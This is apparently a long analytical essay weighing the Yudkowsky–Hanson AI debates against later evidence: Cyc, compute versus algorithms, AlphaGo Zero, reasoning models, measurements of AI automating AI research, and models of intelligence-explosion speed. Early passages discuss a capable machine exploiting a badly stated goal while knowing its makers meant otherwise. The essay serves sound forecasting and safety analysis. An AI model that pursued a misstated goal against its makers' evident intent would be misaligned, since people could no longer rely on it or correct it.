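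His critics gave two examples of how this might happen by accident. In the first, programmers give a machine a fixed arithmetic routine with a bug in it. Even if the machine were brilliant at everything else, it would check its sums with the same routine and get the same wrong answers. The second example was real. George Dantzig, a pioneer of mathematical optimisation, once had a computer work out his weight-loss diet, and it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. The program had correctly solved the problem he gave it. His wife could laugh at the result, but people won't have time to check every plan of a machine that acts on its own.

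Both examples come from programs with narrow abilities, so they don't show whether a machine that understands people could have the same fault. The checking code also had a weakness, because the machine would have to explain a plan in terms people understand to get it approved, and its concepts might not match theirs. One commenter pointed out that the seven billion examples include people who will kill someone for inconveniencing them. Loosemore kept most of his own design secret because he thought it powerful enough to be dangerous, so nobody else could test it.

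### What each side expected people to see

Some of these claims concern superintelligence, which nobody could observe in 2014. Others imply something about weaker machines that people could check.

- Hibbard expected a machine that earns rewards for agreeing with people to sort things as people do, wherever most people agree. Yudkowsky expected its categories to match ours on familiar examples and to come apart on new ones, particularly where the answer depends on human values.
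- Yudkowsky expected a machine with a flawed goal to behave well until it was able to score highly in some other way. Hibbard expected good behaviour before and after that point, so a weak machine that behaves well is evidence for neither of them.
- If Yudkowsky was right about patches, makers who block one unwanted way of reaching a goal should find the machine using another. Loosemore expected a machine with enough weak constraints to reject most such plans without a special rule for each.
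- Bensinger thought a machine could know exactly what its makers meant and still do something else. Loosemore expected an intelligent machine to treat such a mismatch as a fault, and to report or correct it.
- Loosemore expected absurdly literal behaviour to appear early and to keep a machine from ever becoming very capable. His critics thought a machine could become highly capable and still exploit a badly stated goal.
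- Loosemore also predicted that the first general machines would not be of the logical kind, with clear symbols and written goals, but would work through large numbers of weak constraints.

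## Whether progress came from a few insights or from computing power and human text

Much of the dispute about goals can't be settled yet, because nobody has seen a superintelligence with a badly stated goal. But people have built AI systems with broad abilities, and how they did it bears directly on four predictions Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over between 2008 and 2011. The two disagreed about whether typing in knowledge by hand would help, whether copied brains would come before AI, how much computing power AI would need, and whether a well-designed machine could do without what people already knew.

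### Facts entered by hand

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984. His earlier program EURISKO had convinced him that programs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge, so the plan was for his staff to type in common-sense facts until the system had enough knowledge to read and learn for itself. They wrote the facts in a logical notation (roughly, "Bob works-as engineer"), and a separate part of the program drew conclusions from them.

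On 29 November 2008 Hanson asked the AGI list for the best critiques of Cyc as it then stood, and Stephen Reed, a researcher who knew its technology, offered to answer questions. Two days later Hanson published "I Heart Cyc", which praised the project's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration". If knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought, he wrote, serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's knowledge into their own systems. He also thought an AI that could use Cyc would be feasible well before one that could use ordinary human writing, because Cyc was much tidier.

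Yudkowsky replied that Cyc consisted almost entirely of "fake knowledge". He suggested replacing every English name in an AI program with a random symbol to see what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before. He thought Cyc might still be able to count but would turn out to contain no knowledge of the real world. Hanson answered that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation.

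Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, but language models make his reasoning look weaker. A language model receives text as a series of arbitrary numbers, one for each token, and would be just as capable if developers had shuffled the numbering before training. A machine can evidently learn a great deal from meaningless symbols if it sees enough of them in use. Cyc had too few symbols and no good way to learn from them.

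*Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) estimates that Cyc took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to accumulate about 30 million assertions, or nearly $7 per assertion and about 15,000 assertions per person-year. Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough, but Cyc never became able to teach itself. It did find some uses. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the Cleveland Clinic used it to find patients for clinical studies. Cyc was supposed to give a clear chain of reasoning for each choice, which is still hard to get from a language model. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), a paper with 32 authors, calls for a new resource in the same spirit as Cyc.

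Even so, Yudkowsky was right on this point. Developers built language models that could use ordinary writing without needing to import Cyc. Hanson had already partly conceded by 2011, when he wrote that Cyc might not have enough content yet, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

### Copies of brains

In November 2008, Hanson explained why he expected brain emulations to arrive before hand-built AI. Trends in the necessary technology suggested that emulation would take "about two to six decades", and most older AI researchers thought that hand-built AI was many decades away. Yudkowsky expected AI first but wouldn't name a decade.

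Hanson's range for emulation runs from 2028 to 2068, so that forecast hasn't failed. His mistake was to trust the older researchers about AI. In 2011 he also pointed out that an almost-right emulation doesn't work at all, so the lack of a half-working human emulation is weaker evidence against his forecast than it seems. Still, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* found that emulations looked as distant in 2023 as in 2008, while AI seemed well on its way.

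So far this point strongly favours Yudkowsky, and it will be settled if a machine that plainly meets the definition of AGI arrives before an emulation does. But he doesn't gain much by it. If Hanson gave AI a 45 per cent chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave it 80 per cent, that outcome would favour Yudkowsky by less than two to one, or about 0.8 bits of evidence.

Hanson usually described the alternative to brain emulation as "direct hand-coding", but nobody hand-coded what a language model knows. Pretraining is in one respect closer to emulation, because it also takes the contents of a mind from people, though from their writing instead of scans of their brains.

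### Computing power and algorithms

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought a desktop computer could run a human-level mind, and in his closing remarks in 2011 he still pictured the first working AI on "a 2 GHz processor". In 2013 he expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", although he couldn't rule out a large agency using huge amounts of hardware from the start. Hanson wrote in July 2011 that most successes in AI come "when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously".

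To compare insights with computing power, researchers ask how much computation an old method would need to match a new one. If the new method reaches the same loss with a hundredth of the computation, the gain is a factor of 100. In 2024 Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of published language models and estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The computation that developers used grew about ten-million-fold. Because these factors multiply, their contributions are compared using logarithms, which are about 4.3 and 7. On that estimate, algorithms accounted for 38 per cent of the progress and computing power for the rest.

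The figure of 22,000 didn't show which algorithms were responsible, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce it by experiment. They changed the components of a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Together, the improvements they tested gave a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Including published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested left the total below 100.

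They found most of the missing progress when they trained both networks at several sizes, because the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. For each network, the loss falls towards an unavoidable minimum as the computation C increases:

loss − minimum = a · C^(−α)

The Transformer had the larger exponent α. The factor by which it reduces the necessary computation is therefore

saving = k · C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

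where k is a constant. If the exponents were equal, the saving would be the same at every scale. With exponents of, say, 0.08 and 0.10, it grows by a factor of 2.5 whenever C grows a hundredfold. In the experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extended to the scale of 2023, the trend gives a factor of 352.

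A second change also helped more at large scale. Developers have to divide a computing budget between a bigger network and more text. An influential rule from 2020 allotted too much to the network, and a 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla, increased both equally. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from this correction at a factor of 3.7, and the gain from the smaller changes they included at 2.6. Together with the first change, the total is about 3,360, and the two big changes make up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a very small training run, the total might be only 20, which is less than the 32-fold hardware gain expected from ten years of Moore's law.

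The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. The experiments also leave out datasets and everything after 2023, including the reinforcement learning behind recent models. Even so, most of the measured gain came from two changes, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's handful of deep insights than to the thousands of small advances Hanson expected. But those changes mainly helped people with enormous computers. On a small machine the Transformer looked like a modest improvement, so a team in a basement might have discovered it without realising its importance.

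This method may also miss some of Hanson's small advances. Some changes hardly reduce the computation needed but keep a large training run from breaking down, or let thousands of chips work together. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. It is still an open question whether progress comes mostly from a few insights or from many.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used finished models instead of experiments. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related each one's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training computation, release date and developer. Ten times the computation raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, enough to lift a model from 50 to 69 per cent. Techniques that spread through the whole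 field were worth a factor of 7.5 in computation, while the computation behind the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold. In log-odds, this comes to

computing power: 0.79 × log₁₀(5,000) ≈ 2.9

shared techniques: 0.79 × log₁₀(7.5) ≈ 0.7

They concluded that computing power explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. The picture is different for small models. Among the main developers, the computation needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50. Better methods therefore did a lot to make existing abilities cheap, but less to produce new ones. (The computation was estimated from the numbers of parameters and tokens, so it says little about reinforcement learning.)

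The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that training computation for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. By these figures, algorithmic improvements account for 30 to 53 per cent of the combined growth.

| Estimate | Period | Growth in computing power | Gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | about 10,000,000× | 22,000× |
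| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | (not estimated separately) | 3,360× at the scale of 2023, perhaps 20× in a very small run |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025, top models | nearly 5,000× | 7.5× from shared techniques |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | each year | about 5× | 2–6× |

Data has no separate column because these methods don't cleanly separate it from computing power and algorithms. Training datasets grew about 2.5-fold a year, but the computation in a training run is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so more text already counts as more computing power. Better text counts, if at all, as an algorithmic improvement. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, while a newer one reportedly gave a tenfold gain.

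Algorithms matter in all of these estimates, and the highest yearly figure puts them slightly ahead. But Yudkowsky had predicted that AI wouldn't need much hardware, and every leading language model has needed a vast amount. Hanson therefore made the better forecast of how people would build AI.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky has since argued, in a discussion with Richard Ngo, that AI researchers use so much computing power because of their own "cognitive limitations", and that nothing in computer science requires it. On this view, cleverer people could have built the same abilities with far less computing power. He added that such limitations are also real, and often stable.

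That may be true, but almost any amount of computing would fit it, so it needs a test. A 2 GHz processor that does ten operations per cycle gets through about 6 × 10^17 operations in a year. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26, or more than a hundred million times as many. (Running a finished mind takes much less than training one, and Yudkowsky's estimate was about running it. But his AI would have had to do its learning on some machine too.)

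The clearest evidence for him would be a system that learned, with roughly the desktop's computing power, to do what a current language model does. It would have to learn without a larger model's outputs, because otherwise it would depend on the computing power used to train that model. Weaker evidence would be a thousandfold or greater improvement in very small training runs, where Gundlach and colleagues found perhaps a twentyfold improvement in eleven years.

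AI systems already contribute to AI research. If they became much better than people at designing algorithms, worked on this problem for years and still found only gains that appear at large scale, that would be evidence against him, because it would be hard to keep blaming human limitations. Until something like this happens, what a small computer could do in principle remains an open question.

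### Go without human games

Hanson said in 2011 that a new machine would stay far behind us "unless there's some way it can inherit what we have". Yudkowsky agreed that it would want our knowledge, but he thought that getting it would be easy. In his scenario, a team first uses a few key insights to build an AI whose architecture lets it read, and the AI then "sucks a lot of information off the Internet". He also thought that a machine with good enough architecture could produce new knowledge millions of times faster than civilisation had, in which case inherited knowledge would hardly matter.

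His best example came in 2017 with DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. Its neural network took a Go position, suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search procedure used this output to look ahead and choose a better move than the network would have chosen by itself. The program played against itself this way, and after each batch of games DeepMind's training procedure adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner. The improved network then made the search better. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, learned without any human games, and within days played better than any human.

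Yudkowsky pointed out that the Go program got better when its designers threw away all the knowledge of the game that people had built up over centuries. "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap," he wrote, summing up what he had believed all along. Hanson thought the result was very weak evidence, because his view had always been compatible with narrow tools improving quickly without much content.

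The early language models were much better evidence for Hanson, because they learned from a large share of everything people had written. 1a3orn noticed that Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model credited 18 people for the data, more than for the architecture. Even DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II began by learning from human matches, and StarCraft II is closer to real life than Go because players can't see everything.

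Pretraining also reversed the order that Yudkowsky had imagined, because machines became clever by reading the internet, whereas he expected them to be clever before they read it. Lenat had the order wrong as well, since he thought a program would need millions of hand-entered facts before it could learn from books.

### Practice with an automatic checker

Reinforcement learning has since revived part of Yudkowsky's case. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers but gave it no worked solutions to imitate. Its success rate on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. It learned to write longer chains of reasoning and recheck its steps, because attempts that did so succeeded more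 often.

Machine-checked mathematics suits this training particularly well because the model writes proofs in a formal language such as Lean and a program checks every step. The model is rewarded only if the proof is correct, even if no mathematician would have thought of it. Because the checking is automatic, developers can turn more computing power directly into more practice. By 2026 AI systems were producing computer-checked proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before, which they couldn't have copied from human writing. Yudkowsky expected this kind of progress, while Hanson's emphasis on inherited content gave no reason to expect it.

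But R1-Zero didn't start from zero in the way AlphaGo Zero did. DeepSeek had already pretrained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and there is a good reason for starting there. Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, so it needs some successes to work with. Two programs that play Go at random will still finish the game, and one of them will win, so there is something to learn from the first day. A random string of symbols is almost never a proof. Suppose that a proof takes 100 tokens and that a network picks each one at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Its chance of writing that proof is

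(1/50,000)^100 ≈ 10^(−470)

and it would never earn its first reward. A pretrained model might find a proof once in a hundred attempts. If it makes 64 attempts, it has a 47 per cent chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 0.47

From there, training can raise the success rate quickly. People also wrote most of the problems, the definitions, and the libraries of earlier theorems that a proof in Lean can cite. The model therefore goes beyond human knowledge after absorbing a great deal of it.

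Practice of this kind also works best where results are easy to check. A computer can check a proof in seconds, but not a medical treatment or a peace treaty. In 2017 Yudkowsky foresaw that Hanson's side might use this point to argue that the world contains many facts that even a very fast thinker would find hard to discover. He thought people should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. The assumption is reasonable, and close to Mahoney's argument that a sealed-off AI can't learn facts about the outside world.

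For Go, the question is settled in Yudkowsky's favour, because human knowledge turned out to be unnecessary. For general ability, the evidence leans towards Hanson, because every broadly capable system so far has started from human text. It would favour Yudkowsky if a network trained only by practice, with no human writing, became competent in many unrelated subjects. He would also gain some support if developers could cut the pretraining text a hundredfold and make up the difference with practice, since that would begin to suggest that human text is helpful but not essential.

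### Who foresaw one general network?

Language models also surprised people because a single network, with much the same design throughout, can write a contract, translate a poem and debug a program. Both sides have tried to claim this as evidence for their views. Yudkowsky later told Ngo that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist", and that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky had argued. In the same conversation, he remembered the "Car Design Cortex" argument that 1a3orn couldn't find in the debate.

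In a related claim from the debate, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a machine to replace a human in a job like biology research without building one that could learn many other jobs. He compared this to having an economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He made an exception for chess, because Deep Blue could win in an inhuman, specialised way. This was a good prediction about breadth, since the most capable systems of 2026 can do a broad range of tasks.

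An AI with broad abilities isn't necessarily simple, however. It could still need a hundred different parts, and Yudkowsky's own 2002 design called for many specialised parts that worked together like organs. In 2011 he again described the brain as a set of major systems doing particular tasks. His estimate that AI was about ten insights away doesn't imply that AI would be simple either. As 1a3orn observed, a few insights are enough to explain how to steer a rocket, but rockets are complicated.

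Hanson's position was further off. He said that a human head contains millions of algorithms, and he expected computers to acquire them gradually. He compared "intelligence" to the "betterness" of New York, which covers a vast range of things we care about and can't be found in any one place. Someone who believed this would have been surprised that one training procedure could improve a machine at law, poetry and programming at once. But the trained network does look rather like his city, because its design fits into a short program and nearly everything useful is in the billions of numbers that training produces.

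The evidence leans towards Yudkowsky on breadth, but neither man made a clear enough prediction about simplicity to deserve credit. Others came closer. In a 2008 blog comment, Luzr correctly described the design as a small program with a vast number of learned coefficients. Mahoney had argued in 1999 that learning to predict text would be enough, though he later expected AGI to be a network of specialists. Yudkowsky has credited Demis Hassabis of DeepMind with predicting that deep learning would work, and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, with predicting that adding more layers would lead to GPT-2 and GPT-3 rather than stop producing gains.

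## Whether AI that helps build AI improves within weeks or over years

The old debates treated two questions about takeoff as one. The first is how long AI takes to go from below human ability to above it, and the second is how fast it improves once it can do AI research without people. AI might take years to reach human ability and then, working alone, far surpass it within a week. AI has already closed much of the gap with people, and several groups have measured its progress, but no AI yet does AI research alone.

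### Through the human range

In his May 2008 post *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky drew a scale of intelligence that put the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point, with the chimpanzee some way behind. An AI that climbed this scale at a steady rate would pass through the human range quickly.

The longest series of measurements comes from METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then works out the task length at which a model fails half the time. GPT-3, released in 2020, could do only tasks that take a person a few seconds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the later figures for the company's Claude models.

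| Date | Model | Length of task, in human time |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | a few seconds |
| March 2024 | Claude Opus 3 | about 4 minutes |
| early 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 1.5 hours |
| early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |

The increase from four minutes to twelve hours is a factor of 180, or about seven and a half doublings in two years. That is about one doubling every three months, compared with one every seven months in the years up to 2024. Progress has been very fast and has sped up, but no model went from minutes to months in one step.

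Scores on a single test can rise much more abruptly. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* A test like this hardly registers progress while all its problems are too hard, and then models solve nearly all of them in about a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the effect with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but its rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate, changes society completely.

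The clearest jump so far came with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found it about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. A seven-month lead is surprising, but Yudkowsky had expected an AI to get decades ahead. The model's size may explain part of the jump. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the same model, cites leaked information that it belongs to a new and larger class. If so, progress could slow again with later models.

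Epoch AI also combines many tests into one index, estimating the difficulty of every test and the ability of every model together so that it can compare models that never took the same test. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the change to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were still too weak in 2024 to help much with building their successors, so this acceleration came from a good human idea rather than from AI improving AI.

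Benchmarks probably overstate how well the models do real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths projected from METR's series with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six leading models on work from its own office, and none met its standard for employees (*Our latest work*), though the same models can solve nearly all of FrontierMath. Human ability therefore covers a wide range, and AI is moving through that range at different times in different skills.

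This rules out one version of hard takeoff, in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it within weeks. Yudkowsky had thought the leap might begin before any AI had impressed anybody, but it didn't. In 2010 Goertzel expected fairly gradual progress, with time to experiment on early systems, which describes the years since 2020 much better. A leap could still come later, once AI can improve itself without people.

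### How much of the research AI does

Before February 2025 Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent, and by September over 90 per cent, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). The amount of code per engineer reached 8 times its 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 and more than 45 times in the third. Engineers can hardly have become five times as productive in one quarter, and Anthropic itself called the figure of 8 almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90 per cent of the code would be less than twice as productive, because when code is easy to produce, people use it for things that are barely worth doing.

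Anthropic then counted tasks instead of lines of code, and published the results in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part in it on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human). In August Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, and did none of it entirely alone.

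Because Claude was grading Claude, the 26 per cent figure could easily be inaccurate. The rise since February is more believable if the same grader rated both months.

OpenAI has published less flattering numbers. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff were running agents for 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked. But a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents finish a task with no help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on tasks of two to four hours,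 and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users.

People at both companies still decide what to work on, and many of them expect this to be the hardest part for AI. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest the next step. In 64 per cent of cases, another Claude, which knew how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's. Because the sample included only human mistakes, the result is little evidence of who has better judgement overall.

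Jaffe and Sherburn made a fairer comparison in *TasteVal* (October 2026). On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. But there were only eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen the questions in advance. In August, before Opus 5.5 came out, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* had found that agents still struggled with this kind of research. Its writers, well-known doubters of an intelligence explosion, called their results tentative.

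### A hundred-day project

Writing code is only one of the things a research project needs. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 30 go on writing code, 30 on setting up and analysing experiments, 30 on waiting for computers and 10 on deciding what to do. These numbers are invented, but any similar split leads to the same conclusion. If a stage takes up a given share of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

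1 / Σ (share ÷ s)

The columns of the table add one improvement at a time.

| Days spent on | At first | Coding 10× faster | Setup and analysis 5× faster | Experiments 2.3× more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 30 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Setup and analysis | 30 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Waiting for computers | 30 | 30 | 30 | 13 |
| Deciding | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 49 | 32 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

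Writing code ten times faster makes the project only 1.4 times faster, and writing it instantly would hardly improve on that. After the next improvement, waiting and deciding take up 40 of the 49 days. OpenAI similarly expects the least automatable tasks and the supply of computing power to limit progress more and more. The last column uses TasteVal's figure and shows that better judgement about experiments could matter more than any further gain in coding, because an AI that wastes fewer experiments spends less time waiting for them.

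### Twice as fast at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic investigating whether using AI to help build its models had made them improve faster. They interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Their report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it.

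Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates from other ways of analysing the data ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration, but adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

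Few people had expected this so soon. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted a twofold acceleration around the start of 2028. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. As late as August, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

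The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggested a more ordinary explanation, that Anthropic may have got the benefit of reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents with that. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025. Another commenter, Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argued that if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, it should also have made a clear difference at OpenAI, whose models aren't far behind. But OpenAI's charts show use of agents and lines of code rising sharply while the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off.

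These objections are serious, because a change of slope looks the same whatever caused it. METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redacted parts, so outsiders can't check them. The levelling-off in the number of experiments is weaker evidence than it looks, since researchers who choose better experiments need fewer. The evidence favours some acceleration due to AI, but other causes could still explain most of the factor of two.

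If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment. Suppose that computing power and better algorithms each normally contribute half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate and the total is to double, algorithms must improve s times as fast as before, where

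0.5 + 0.5 × s = 2, so s = 3

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments is fixed, output rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Allowing for some uncertainty about labour's relative importance (s), Cotra estimates that tripling output takes 4 to 9 times the labour, then raises this to perhaps 10 for today because the easy ideas are found first.

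Other estimates of the labour speed-up needed to double the pace of AI progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about 5 times, and estimates that the AI Futures Project's model would imply about 8. Anthropic had said that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, which would make it about 40. Depending on which estimate is right, a reported tenfold gain could mean that the pace of progress has more than doubled or barely changed.

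Cotra was struck that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12, close to the calculated figure. That agreement is weak evidence. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticised its staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, mentions a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them.

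### What k would have to be

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to lead to a bigger one, meaning that Yudkowsky's multiplier k has to stay above 1. Doubling the pace once isn't enough. Researchers have recently used several models to study whether an explosion could happen through software alone, with no more chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use a quantity r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. They thought r could well be above 1.

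Their r turns into k quite directly. Suppose that AI does all the research. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Twice the research effort gives r further doublings, those lead to r² more, and so on. Measured in doublings, each gain is r times the last, so

k = r

This assumes that research needs only researchers. If it also needs experiments, and the number of chips is fixed, extra researchers help less. Write a for the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1 per cent. Then

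k = a × r

Cotra's assumption makes *a* equal to ½. With *r* at 1.4, *k* is 1.4 if experiments don't matter, which would mean an explosion, and 0.7 if they matter as much as labour, which would mean a fizzle. The value of *a* hasn't been measured well enough to choose between them. Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, which raises *a*, but only if small experiments are good enough. Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest they may not be, since the largest algorithmic gains they measured appeared fully only at large scale.

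Even if we knew k, we couldn't work out from it alone how long an explosion would take. Suppose that software efficiency first doubles in four months, that the need for experiments doesn't slow research, and that k stays fixed. The next doubling needs 2^(1/k) times as much research, but there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it, so each doubling takes 2^(1/k − 1) times as long as the one before.

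| k | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time for the tenth alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 years | 19 months |
| 1 | 3 years 4 months | 4 months |
| 1.2 | 2 years 1 month | 6 weeks |
| 2 | 13 months | 5 days |
| 3 | 11 months | 2 days |

Below 1, progress slows down but doesn't stop, because the AI researchers carry on working. At k = 3 the whole climb still takes most of a year, nearly all of it spent on the first few doublings, while the last ones take days. A takeoff of "weeks" and a takeoff of "years" can therefore be the same takeoff with the clock started at different points. (In reality k would fall eventually, since there must be some limit to how efficient software can get.)

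We can't infer k from METR's estimate, because progress speeds up while AI is taking over research from people, even if k is well below 1. Raising AI's share of the work from 1 per cent to 26 per cent gives a boost, and so would raising it from 26 to 100 per cent. Once AI does all the work, it can get no further boost this way, and only then would the pace depend on k and the supply of chips.

### Christiano's gradual takeoff

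The best-known defender of a gradual takeoff today is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who argued Hanson's side in 2018 without relying on brain emulations. He expected the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. It now grows roughly 3 per cent a year and doubles in about 25 years. Doubling in four years would require annual growth of about 19 per cent, and doubling in one year would require 100 per cent. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be much faster than anything in economic history. He also gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

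Paul Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving itself, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it, and people will already be using that one. This has happened. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. But this is only weak evidence against Eliezer Yudkowsky's view. When the two men argued in 2021, Yudkowsky sketched a takeoff in which an AI inside DeepMind tentatively helped to build smaller ones, and the next version worked on itself. He granted that one can always find something continuous by looking hard enough. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, for example, it was almost critical but produced hardly any power.

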